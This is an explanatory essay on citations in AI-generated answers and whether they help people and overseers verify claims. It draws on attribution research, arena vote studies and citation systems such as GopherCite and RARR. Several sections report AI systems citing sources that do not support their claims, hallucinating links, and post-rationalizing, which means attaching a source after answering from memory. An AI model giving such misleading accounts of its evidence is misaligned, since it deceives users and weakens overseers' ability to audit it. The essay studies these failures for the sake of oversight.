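# Citations in AI answers as an aid to human verification

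## Cited answers and what it means to verify one

A cited answer is text from an AI system that links its statements to documents offered as evidence, usually through numbered links at the ends of sentences. The systems are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes web search as standard at all the major providers, each of which also offers a "deep research" mode. A deep research agent runs many searches by itself and writes a long report with citations. Cited answers appeal to customers because someone who could not have written an answer may still be able to check it.

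A model without documents to consult answers from what it learned in training. That knowledge stops at a certain date, and models also hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible text that has no basis. The usual remedy is grounding, which means having the model answer from documents that someone supplies or a search retrieves. In the most common form, retrieval-augmented generation, a search component first fetches passages, and the model then writes its answer with those passages in its input.

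Grounding and citation are separate features. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, notes that standard retrieval-augmented generation gives no references unless its designers add a mechanism for them. AI answers can also contain citations without grounding. In 2023, a court sanctioned a New York attorney for a brief whose case citations ChatGPT had made up.

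A grounded answer can still be false. The benchmark in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) scores a model on whether its text is accurate with respect to a document in the prompt, even if the document itself is wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which reuses the same prompts, describes an instruction to answer only from the document and guidelines that steered prompt writers away from questions requiring mathematical or logical reasoning. A high score on such a test is good evidence that a model can stay close to a text, but much weaker evidence of how it performs when it has to work something out.

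### An invented example: the town and its buses

The town, reports and figures in this example are invented. A town council asks an AI system what to do about its diesel buses. Report A counts the fleet and puts the running cost of diesel buses at $0.90 a mile. Report B puts the running cost of electric buses at $0.60 a mile. Report C covers the range electric buses lose in winter. The system's answer makes four statements and omits one matter.

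| In the answer | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The town has 84 diesel buses. | Quoted fact | The count in report A |
| Electric buses save $0.30 a mile. | Calculation | $0.90 from A less $0.60 from B |
| The town would therefore save money over ten years. | Inference | The system's own step from the saving per mile |
| The town should switch within five years. | Judgment | The system's own recommendation |
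| (Nothing about winter range) | Omission | Report C, which goes unmentioned |

The number of buses is the only item in the answer that a reader could find on a page as stated, even though the links to A and B after the opening sentences make the whole answer look well sourced.

### What counts as support

Here, a claim is one statement in an answer that a person can judge true or false by itself. To decide whether a passage supports a claim, researchers need a test that different people can apply with similar results. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed one called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A statement *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would, at some chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". Most of the rest of the framework specifies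 how to determine what *s* means.

In Rashkin and colleagues' running example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies that he was 25. An annotator can't check that reply on its own, because "he" could be anyone and the reply includes no date. The annotator first has to use the conversation to restore the full meaning, which is that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" was released. Linguists call such a restored sentence an explicature. The cited Wikipedia paragraph dates Harrison's birth to February 1943 and the album's release to November 1968. It doesn't give his age at the release, but a reader can work it out from the dates, and Rashkin and colleagues count the claim as attributable. Their definition also ties each statement to a time, because the meaning of a sentence such as "he died over 15 years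 ago" depends on when someone says it.

Annotators apply the test in two stages. They first see the system's output, with any preceding conversation but without the source, and say whether they can interpret all the information in it. Hiding the source proved important because annotators who can see it can use it to fill gaps in the output. If the output passes, annotators then see the source and say whether it fully supports everything in the output. They must answer "no" if there is misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail, even if the problem affects only one span.

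Trained annotators apply the test fairly consistently. Their agreement on support, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets. Agreement with two of the researchers, who rated 50 examples from each of two datasets, was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61. Many of the disagreements over question answering concerned names. For example, whether a passage about "mayer" and his charity supports a claim about John Mayer depends on how much the reader assumes. Judging support also takes time. Even with the source already on their screens, practised annotators spent about 73 seconds on a short conversational answer and about 264 seconds on a news summary.

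AIS covers statements about the external world, but not commands, small talk, or questions that carry no presuppositions. In the bus example, it applies easily to the count of 84. The saving of $0.30 a mile resembles another of the paper's examples, in which a system adds the run-times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) to get 558 minutes for the trilogy. The addition is simple, but the reader must assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. Similarly, "According to A and B, electric buses save $0.30 a mile" holds only if both reports count the same costs. If A includes maintenance and B covers only electricity, the claim is unsupported even though the subtraction is correct.

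A careful reader would not affirm that, according to A and B, the town will save money over ten years, because neither report, as described, gives the price of a new bus. The recommendation to switch could pass the test only if some report made the same recommendation. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) exempts "debatable or subjective text" from the demand that every statement have a reference. That is reasonable as a rule for writers, but it leaves the recommendation, the most important sentence for the council, without any check. The test also can't be applied to winter range, because the answer has no sentence about it.

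### Four questions behind one footnote

Verifying a cited claim can mean checking that the source exists, that it supports the claim, that the claim is true, or that the model got the claim from that source. In practice, some of these can be true when others are false, and each requires a different check. A reader who sees a link after a sentence can easily assume all four.

Checking that a cited source exists is the easiest step. Rao and colleagues tested the links in answers from ten models and agents, and looked up every dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not. Depending on the system, they classed 3% to 13% of links as hallucinated. This method misclassifies real pages that vanished without being archived. When the researchers gave three models a small link-checking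 tool, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for each, though the tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links because of paywalls, blocking and similar obstacles. The systems tested were models from 2024 and 2025 that their makers have since replaced, so the rates may be out of date, but link checking seems likely to remain useful.

A citation can have a working link to a page on the right topic even if the page doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that these surface qualities may create a false sense of trust in citations that are factually inaccurate. To verify support, a reader has to compare the cited passage with the claim, as the AIS annotators did.

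A cited source can therefore support a false answer or fail to support a true one. Report A's count may be wrong, or the town may have sold ten buses since the report was published, and the footnote would still be accurate about A. Rashkin and colleagues call verification against a known source a "necessary but not sufficient" step, and leave the quality of the source to other measures. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, treat this as an advantage, because raters can judge whether a passage supports an answer without judging whether the answer is true, which is hard for all but the simplest questions. Separating the two judgements is sensible for researchers, but a member of the public may not realise that the answer's truth still has to be checked.

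A true claim can also lack support. One human-written answer in the AIS study correctly dates the musical *Carousel* to 1945, but the cited passage, which is about Liverpool football club, mentions the musical without giving a year. People often write things their sources don't fully support. In the study's news dataset, journalists had written the reference summaries as article highlights, and annotators found only 54% of the interpretable ones fully attributable to the article. A failed support check is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't establish that the claim is wrong.

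The last question, where the model got the claim, is the hardest to settle because the reader may see the same page whether the claim came from the cited source or from the model's memory. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the capital of Germany as an example. One model reads a retrieved document, answers "Berlin" and cites it. Another answers "Berlin" from memory, then finds a matching document and cites that, producing identical output. Wallat and colleagues call the second pattern post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it.

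To look for post-rationalization, the researchers took a few words from a statement the model had supported with a citation, pasted them into a different document, and ran the question again. The model was Command R+, which Cohere trained for grounded answers. When it repeated the statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but not cited in the original answer. The paper's figure of "up to 57%" is the highest of three conditions for one model on one dataset.

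Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on small open models and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model names Heath Ledger as the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cites an article on Ledger. After the experimenters paste four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gives the same answer but cites the episode. Their baseline model followed the planted words for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set from the wider web.

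Both experiments show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage other than the one that supports the claim. They are weaker evidence about where the answer came from, since a model that drew on the Ledger article and then attached the wrong label would behave in the same way. Because the passages were doctored, the experiments also don't measure how often citations go wrong in ordinary use. Citations seem to be an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer, but it is too early to quantify how unreliable they are in current commercial products.

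The vocabulary adds to the confusion. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) calls a citation "faithful" if its source supports the claim. It found that longer excerpts from each retrieved source raised faithfulness from 0.45 to 0.58, but that result is about support and has no bearing on what Wallat and colleagues measured.

### Checking an answer and checking a model

How much each of the four questions matters depends on who is checking and why. Oversight is human checking of AI outputs or conduct in order to correct, train or restrain the system. Its simplest case is a user checking one answer, like the council member with the bus report on her screen. She has one decision to make and wants to avoid acting on a wrong claim, so how the model arrived at the claim mostly doesn't matter to her. If report A exists, contains the figure 84 and is right, she can rely on the figure whether the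 model took it from A or from memory.

Wallat and colleagues would disagree, arguing that in fields such as law and medicine, where the documents are complex and hard to check, users need to know that the model actually relied on its sources. This argument is strongest when readers cannot judge for themselves whether a source supports the answer, and so treat the citation as a sign of careful work. It is considerably weaker when readers can open the page and understand it.

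Overseers such as developers, auditors and regulators use answers as samples of how a system behaves, including in the many answers that nobody will read closely. Bohnet and colleagues point out that when a passage accompanies each answer, raters need not search for evidence from scratch, and developers need not compile a list of acceptable answers for every question. The system can then be scored by the share of test answers that most raters judge to be supported by the cited passage. This score measures only support, so a system could do well on it while habitually citing poor sources or attaching sources after writing the answers.

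Overseers may also be able to see the steps that led to an answer. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied deep research systems in which several agents, each a model with its own task, pass notes to one another. They compared each agent's output with its input and traced faulty sentences in the final report back to the agent that introduced them. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the agent that gathers notes made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. Yet 84.7% of the errors in the finished reports originated with the orchestrator, about 31% of them hallucinations and the rest citation mistakes. The study used only 20 research tasks, and its automated judge matched human labels on 76% of a 50-sentence sample, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, two simple changes suggested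 by the diagnosis raised citation recall, roughly the share of claims that their cited sources support, by 5%.

With effort, a reader of the finished report could have found the faulty sentences, but not the stage that produced them. Similarly, the council member can notice that the winter range of the town's buses is missing only if she happens to think of winter, and even then she can't tell which stage left it out. Someone with the system's search records could see whether the system had fetched report C and dropped it, or had never looked.

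## The case that commercial demand for citations supports oversight

Links, quoted passages and search records cost money to build, and the auditors who would like to have them are rarely the people who buy the product. Optimists expect ordinary customers to pay for them instead. Their argument has four premises:

1. Customers pay for answers they can check.
2. To win those customers, developers build citations into their products and train models to cite well.
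3. Citations make errors cheaper to find.
4. The people who rate, audit and regulate AI systems can use the same citations that customers use.

If all four hold, companies competing for customers will supply part of what oversight needs without a regulator requiring it. That would be unusual for a safety measure, because many others slow a product down or raise its cost, which gives competing companies a reason to skip them.

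Parts of this argument appear in product announcements, technical papers and policy writing, but the whole argument appears in none of them. Anthropic (2025) sells a citation feature to software developers on the grounds that people need to verify the sources behind an answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) come closest to the last two premises in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They trained a model to quote its evidence so that both users and the raters who label training data could judge answers with less effort.

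*Truthful AI* (2021) expects markets to supply too little truthfulness, even though customer demand for truthful systems should lead companies to compete to build them and to prove that they have. Research on truthful design benefits companies that did not pay for it, and some of the gains from truthful systems go to society at large. Buyers also can't pay to avoid false statements that they never notice.

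Citations can help with that last problem by giving buyers a way to notice it, but only if buyers compare the claims with the sources. A buyer who doesn't can't tell a supporting citation from an irrelevant one, so has no reason to pay more for the supporting one. The argument therefore depends on buyers favouring citations that support their claims over citations that only appear to.

### What developers sell

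AI developers clearly supply citations. Anthropic offers a feature called Citations through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software call its models. Willison (2025) described the feature as new on 24 January 2025 in *Anthropic's new Citations API*. A software developer supplies documents, the system splits them into sentences, and the model returns an answer whose claims point to particular sentences. Previously, software developers relied on elaborate prompts asking the model to name its sources, with uneven results. Anthropic does not charge for quoted text in the output, but processing the documents can increase the input cost. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Citations*, all its active models support the feature, and the documentation's example uses Claude Opus 5.5.

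Products for the general public have also begun to cite sources. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) lists Google Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot among the services that combined language models with search engines so that answers could include sources. *SciArena* (2025), a project on answers to scientific questions, compared its own service with ChatGPT's search mode and the deep research products of OpenAI and Google.

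It is less clear what the buyers are paying for. Anthropic's announcement quotes two customers. Thomson Reuters uses Claude in CoCounsel, an assistant for legal and tax professionals. Its head of product said that CoCounsel has to cite its work for attorneys to trust it, and that the company's own citation system had been hard to build and maintain. The chief executive of Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, said that hallucinated sources and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to 0% and references per response had risen by 20%.

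A vendor chose these statements, but they are reasonable evidence that companies selling to professionals want citations. They are weaker evidence that these companies want citations that support the claims they are attached to. The Endex figures cover whether references are real, well formatted and numerous, and 20% more references is an improvement only if the extra ones support the claims. Anthropic also reports that its feature raised "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most systems that developers had built themselves. That is closer to a measure of support, but it comes from an internal evaluation.

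Companies also differ in what they promise about citations. Anthropic describes its citations as references to the passages the model uses to write the answer, which amounts to a claim of citation faithfulness. Worledge and colleagues report that Google has said the sources Gemini cites are not necessarily those it used.

### What users vote for

In surveys, people say that sources matter to them. Worledge and colleagues surveyed 200 people, split evenly across four generations. For high-stakes questions, respondents preferred search engines to language models without citations. Their reasons were the variety of sources, the reliability of the information and knowing where it came from. For research-heavy tasks with lower stakes, they preferred the language models, which they found convenient and better suited to their needs.

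In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), visitors to a public website asked their own questions, read answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for the answer they preferred. Over seven weeks starting in March 2025, the site collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes, covering 13 models and users in 136 countries.

To find out which features went with winning, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise contests into ratings. It gives each AI model a strength, β. The researchers added a term for the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of citations:

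P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here *z* is the difference in the feature, put on a common scale, γ is how strongly the feature is associated with winning, and σ converts the total into a probability. For the number of citations, γ was 0.209, so if two models are equally strong, a one-unit advantage in *z* goes with a rise in the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. The association was stronger for answer length, with a γ of 0.334, which gives about 58%.

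Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, an automated system split the answers into claims, fetched each cited page, and used a language model to label the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting ones had no significant effect. Voters seem to have favoured extra citations about equally whether they supported the claim or were irrelevant to it.

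This is a correlation, and answers with more citations may be better in ways that the statistical model leaves out. The labels also came from a language model, and "irrelevant" included near misses, such as a page on a related topic or a claim that went slightly beyond its source. A voter who clicked on one of those citations might have been satisfied with it. That possibility does little to help the optimistic case, because competition would remove near misses only if buyers noticed them.

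The same votes are some evidence that padding an answer with links is not enough to win. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cited fewer sources than similar models without that step but still did better overall. The top three models were all reasoning models, and they won more than 60% of their contests on average. Miroyan and colleagues saw these models discarding irrelevant search results as they worked.

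Users did not clearly prefer authoritative sources. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too slow to cover recent events. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) fitted the same kind of model to contests in which both answers cited news. Neither the outlets' quality ratings nor their political leaning had a significant effect on the vote. The number of citations no longer had a significant effect either, but the sample was smaller and may not have been large enough to detect one.

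Expert voters behaved differently in *SciArena*, which ran a similar contest for questions about scientific literature. In its first phase, 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training, cast 20,832 votes. Both models in a contest received the same 30 extracts from papers, so their answers differed in how they used the evidence, not in what a search had found.

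| Feature of the answer | Public users, Miroyan and colleagues | Researchers, *SciArena* |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (grouped with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Grouped with irrelevant ones |
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers favoured answers with supporting citations, marked down those with citations that didn't support the text, and hardly responded to the total number of citations. *SciArena* grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so the contradicting ones may account for part of the penalty. This study also used a language model to label the citations. It is still the best evidence that some users distinguish citations that support a claim from those that only appear to.

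Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the *SciArena* comparisons and separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. Eight citations score 0 if they all go to one paper and 3 if they go to eight different papers. An answer with a one-standard-deviation advantage in diversity had a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, while one with the same advantage in number had a 3.5-point lower chance. The researchers who judged the answers apparently liked a wider range of sources and disliked repeated links to the same ones.

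Hou and colleagues found the same pattern, with larger effects, in 169 comparisons from another project with PhD-level annotators. Those annotators also penalised answers in which the numbered citations did not match the reference list, by about 10 points for each standard deviation.

Not every study of scientific answers agrees. In the literature-review contests that *OmniScientist* (2025) describes, answers with more citations consistently won, often against answers that discussed fewer papers in more depth. Some of that preference is sensible, because a literature review is partly meant to cover the field, but *OmniScientist* attributes part of it to a bias towards answers that look comprehensive.

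These preferences matter outside *Search Arena* because developers train models on much the same kind of comparison, in which a rater chooses between two answers. If irrelevant citations sway raters too, training will reward the model for producing them. The fourth premise is that citations serve raters as well as customers, but raters may miss the same problems that customers do.

Developers also often use language models as judges, because expert raters are slow and expensive. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four open-weight models, which could read the answers but, unlike the human voters, could not open the sources. In a further test on the smaller dataset, the researchers damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made all four judges less favourable to that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points.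 Swapping the web addresses, so that titles led to the wrong pages, had a smaller effect of 2.0 to 4.0 points, which was significant for only two judges.

For a person trying to check the answer, the wrong address is probably worse than the wrong year. A developer who relied on such judges would train a model to make its reference list look orderly. Hou and colleagues suggest giving the judges access to the cited documents, which seems an obvious improvement. They did not test the judges that commercial developers use internally, which may already have that access.

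### Useful answers and checkable answers

Buyers who do want support may have to give up something else to get it. Worledge and colleagues compared seven systems on a spectrum from extractive answers, which hand the reader passages from the sources, to abstractive answers, which reword and combine them. They defined five points along it:

- An extractive answer is a list of source passages.
- A quoted answer joins short quotations into running text.
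- A paraphrased answer rewords the quotations without adding or removing information.
- An entailed answer may condense them and draw conclusions that follow from them.
- An abstractive answer may also add claims that the sources do not contain.

One of their test questions was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four quotations about the films and their directors, and the reader had to work out the answer from them. The entailed answer was no, because one director was Argentine and the other British. It was shorter and answered the question, but a reader who wanted to check it had to reassemble the facts from three sources.

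The researchers built one system for each of the five points. They added a sixth that had GPT-4 answer without documents and then searched for matching citations, and used Google Gemini as the seventh. They asked the systems 480 questions. Some were ordinary Google queries, some asked for an explanation for a third-grader, and others required medical advice or several steps of reasoning. Thirty-one trained crowdworkers rated the answers, and the researchers timed them as they checked each sentence against its citations.

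As answers became more abstractive, perceived utility rose by as much as 200%. The share of properly cited sentences, a form of citation recall, fell by as much as 50%, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. Utility was rated on a three-point scale, so the percentage is hard to interpret, though the gain was evidently large. The ratings also reflect how useful an answer seemed to people who might not have known whether it was correct.

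Paraphrased answers took over 40% longer to verify than quoted answers, even though they carry the same information as the quotations behind them. All five systems that the researchers built to represent the spectrum cited short passages, much as Anthropic's feature does, so showing readers the right sentence does not remove the extra work. They still have to decide whether the rewording has changed the meaning.

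Gemini's result is the most interesting for the market argument. The researchers collected its answers in August and September 2024, with citations from its "Double-check response" feature. Those citations fully supported only 15.0% of sentences. Raters found the entailed answers about as fluent and useful as Gemini's, and the entailed answers had far higher citation recall. A trade-off between usefulness and support therefore can't fully explain Gemini's low score.

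There are other possible explanations. Worledge and colleagues mention cost and speed, which matter more in a product than in an experiment. Their own systems also had an advantage on two of the four question sets, because they were given passages known to contain the answer. Google has since replaced the models, so the 15.0% describes only a past version of one feature. Still, it shows that a large company could offer answers that people liked with citations that mostly failed to support them. *Truthful AI* would predict that outcome wherever buyers can't easily see the difference.

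Later studies inform the trade-off mainly by showing what people ask for. Miroyan and colleagues classed only 19.3% of the prompts in their dataset as factual look-ups, which a short quotation can often answer. Most of the rest called for analysis, recommendations, explanations or other work beyond repeating a source. The advantage of longer answers was also less than half as large for look-ups as for prompts in general. If these users are typical, much of the demand is for answers that take the longest to check.

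*SciArena* examined 200 contests, mainly in engineering, between OpenAI's o3, then the highest-rated model, and other strong models. One of o3's advantages was that it explained the cited papers in more detail. An answer that describes what a paper did and found gives the reader more to compare with the source, so this detail may make the answer both more useful and easier to check.

### Buyers who pay for mistakes

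The optimist can accept these findings and reply that visitors to a free voting site are the wrong customers to study, because they pay nothing and a wrong answer may do them little harm. A law firm that files a document with false citations can face fines, damage to its reputation and the suspension of a lawyer's licence. It therefore has good reason to pay for citations that support the claims they are attached to, and to check that they do.

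Some professional products do fit this reply. Worledge and colleagues recommend extractive or quoted answers for lawyers looking for documents, clinicians reading patient histories and researchers looking for papers. These professionals form the argument themselves and mainly need help finding the material. Worledge and colleagues cite Harvey, a company that has supplied law firms with an extractive tool.

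Other professional work requires rewriting, such as turning a conversation between doctor and patient into clinical notes or simplifying a contract for a client. Worledge and colleagues concluded that none of the designs they tested combined high utility with easy verification for such tasks, and that experts still had to check the results. A hospital may be willing to pay for notes that are both well written and quick to verify, but in 2024 that demand would not have been enough to produce them.

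The *SciArena* votes partly support the reply, since people with relevant expertise did penalise bad citations. But those researchers weren't buying anything, nobody would have held them liable for a poor choice, and they had been trained to compare answers. In a separate trial, four researchers spent an hour with each of several services and found the papers cited by *SciArena* more relevant than the sources cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity with search. They complained of occasional blogs and media articles, whereas the public voters in *Search Arena* had slightly favoured answers that cited community blogs. Four people testing a service for its makers can't establish much, but the optimist would expect this contrast.

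Purchasing decisions would be a better test than votes. A firm that checked a random sample of citations before renewing a contract would apply the pressure the argument relies on. If it only counted the links, or asked its staff whether they trusted the product, it would reward the same surface features that swayed the public voters.

The threat of liability is also likely to work better against errors that are easy to expose. Anyone with access to a legal database could discover that the cases in the New York attorney's brief were invented, and opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check. It is harder to notice when a real case doesn't quite support the sentence that cites it, and an investment memo or a clinical summary may never have a hostile reader.

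Professional buyers may also want less than overseers do. A commenter on the forum post *want to win the agi race solve alignment* raises a general form of this objection, that companies have a reason to solve the safety problems that block sales but may neglect others while their systems merely appear safe. Citation faithfulness could easily be one of the neglected problems, because a law firm that reads every cited case before filing has little reason to pay to find out whether the model drew on those cases.

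## How systems attach sources to claims

The model may have generated a link's number as part of its answer, or a separate program may have searched for a matching page afterwards. The method affects what a reader can safely assume about the link, but the link looks the same either way.

### Markers written with the answer

The simplest method is to tell the model to cite. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, gave ChatGPT a question, five numbered passages of 100 words each and two worked examples, and told it to cite passages by number. The model produces a citation number as it produces any other word, by predicting what comes next. A program can easily guarantee that the source exists by checking that the number belongs to one of the supplied passages, but whether the passage supports the sentence depends on the model.

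To measure support automatically, the researchers used a natural language inference model, a classifier that decides whether one text entails another. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the passages P entail the sentence s, and 0 if they don't. If sentence sᵢ cites the set of passages Cᵢ, then:

recall(sᵢ) = 1 if Cᵢ is not empty and φ(Cᵢ, sᵢ) = 1; otherwise 0

Citation recall is the average of this over all the sentences in the answer. Citation precision is an average over citations. A citation c counts as irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without c:

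c is irrelevant if φ(c, sᵢ) = 0 and φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(sᵢ) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, had already built a similar score from the AIS test, which asks whether a reader would affirm "According to these sources, *s*". They averaged human AIS judgments over the n sentences of a text y, comparing each sentence with all the evidence E collected for the text:

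average AIS(y, E) = (1/n) Σᵢ AIS(sᵢ, E)

Suppose the first sentence of the bus answer cites report A, the second cites A and B, and the other two cite nothing. Suppose also that A and B include the same costs.

| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision of each citation | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town has 84 diesel buses. | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Electric buses save $0.30 a mile. | A, B | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
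| The town would save money over ten years. | Nothing | 0 | None to score | 0 |
| The town should switch within five years. | Nothing | 0 | None to score | 0 |
| **Whole answer** | | **2/4 = 50%** | **3/3 = 100%** | **2/4 = 50%** |

Precision is 100% even though half the answer has no support, because a sentence without citations can't lower it. If the second sentence also cited report C, on winter range, C would count as irrelevant and precision would fall to 75%. If the second sentence instead cited only A, recall would fall to 25%, but average AIS would stay at 50% because B would still be in the collected evidence.

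The automatic version of average AIS gives a different result. For each sentence, it takes the highest probability that any single snippet entails the sentence, then averages these probabilities. Neither A nor B entails the saving of $0.30 by itself, so a good classifier would give the bus answer about 25%. A system gets no credit under this method for correctly combining two sources.

Citation precision can also count a relevant source as irrelevant, as Gao, Yen and colleagues acknowledge. If another report stated the $0.30 saving directly and the second sentence cited both it and A, the formula would mark A as irrelevant, even though A supplies half of the calculation. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the same set of GPT-3.5 answers had a precision of 39.5% under this formula and 72.3% under a revised one. Precision figures are therefore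 comparable only if they use the same definition.

On ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT reached 73.6% citation recall and 72.5% citation precision. Sampling four answers and keeping the one with the highest automatic recall raised these figures to 84.8% and 81.6%. This method selects answers by the same measure used to test them, but human raters also saw an improvement. On "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support from their citations. These figures are out of date because the models are from 2023.

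A system can also easily get a high citation score with a bad answer. One that copied the top search result and cited it would score almost perfectly, so the researchers also measured fluency and correctness.

### Quotes that a machine checks

A stricter method has the model quote its evidence and uses software to enforce the wording. GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues built on a model with 280 billion parameters, writes a claim, a document title and a quotation, each inside its own marks. While the model writes the quotation, the software can block any continuation that doesn't appear in the document. This constraint makes every quotation verbatim, whereas the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without it after brief training.

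A quotation can be genuine but irrelevant, and string comparison cannot detect this. The researchers therefore asked paid raters whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was "supported", meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, the system answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page saying so. Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible.

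The raters also said which of two answers they preferred. The researchers used 33,242 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts human preferences. It receives the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the document, because the raters didn't see the rest either. Both the raters and the model can therefore miss a quotation that misleads out of context.

GopherCite sends a question to Google Search, generates many candidate answers from the results, and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. On 115 factual questions, raters found the first answer from one version both plausible and supported 50.4% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers raised this to 80.0%, close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence written by people. On 121 questions that needed an explanation, the best version reached 66.9%.

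GopherCite also uses the reward model's score to decide whether to answer, and replies "I don't know" if its best candidate scores below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported. Declining spares people who check the answers from reading many of the bad ones.

GopherCite failed most clearly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but other raters, who compared the same answers with reference answers, judged only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Such questions are hard to answer well with a supporting quotation, because there may be no page stating that Red Bull does not cause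 wings to grow.

Menick and colleagues list other limits. Search results include unreliable pages, and a quotation can be accurate but cherry-picked, as when it comes from a study that others failed to replicate. Some true claims have no short quotation that supports them. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", a system would have to list every president's occupation. GopherCite also gives only one quotation per answer, so it could support the claim about the town's 84 buses but not a saving calculated from two reports.

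GopherCite's format also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model writes the claim before the quotation, so it chooses the quotation to fit a claim it has already made. It has the search results in its input while writing the claim, and may well have used them. But the researchers trained it to make the claim and the quotation agree, and they say that nothing guarantees the quotation is the reason for the claim.

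### Sources found after writing

Some systems separate the two jobs completely. RARR, from Gao, Dai and colleagues, takes text that any model has already written, looks for evidence, and edits the text where the evidence disagrees with it. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the text and writes search questions that cover each point in it.
2. Google Search returns five pages for each question, and a ranking model picks the most relevant four-sentence snippet.
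3. The language model checks whether the text and the snippet imply the same answer to the question.
4. If they disagree, the model makes a small edit to bring the text into line. The system rejects edits that change too much.
5. The system selects up to five snippets that together cover the questions, and attaches them as a report.

RARR limits its edits because a program could achieve perfect attribution by replacing the text with any page it had found. It kept the original intent of at least 90% of texts. Its edits raised average AIS from 35.4% to 43.4% for factual answers, from 24.5% to 31.5% for chains of reasoning, and from 13.2% to 28.3% for replies in a conversation. Even after editing, the attached snippets did not fully support most sentences.

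The sources in RARR's report are real because they come from a search, but they may not support every claim, partly because RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Irrelevant evidence can also introduce errors. For example, one text correctly said that a television series had aired on NBC, but RARR changed the network to MeTV after finding a page from that channel, which shows the reruns.

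A more serious problem arose when the text contained reasoning. One text said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR found a page saying that he has four, corrected the number, and left the conclusion unchanged. The edit improved the attribution score but made the argument contradict itself. Similarly, if a search showed that electric buses cost $0.95 a mile to run, RARR could correct the figure without changing the recommendation to switch.

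The wording of the search also matters, because a system that looks for pages resembling its own claims will tend to find pages that agree with them. When Gao, Dai and colleagues tried searching with whole sentences instead of questions, the sentence "California actually produces the most peaches" returned an article that agreed with it. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article saying that South Carolina had overtaken California.

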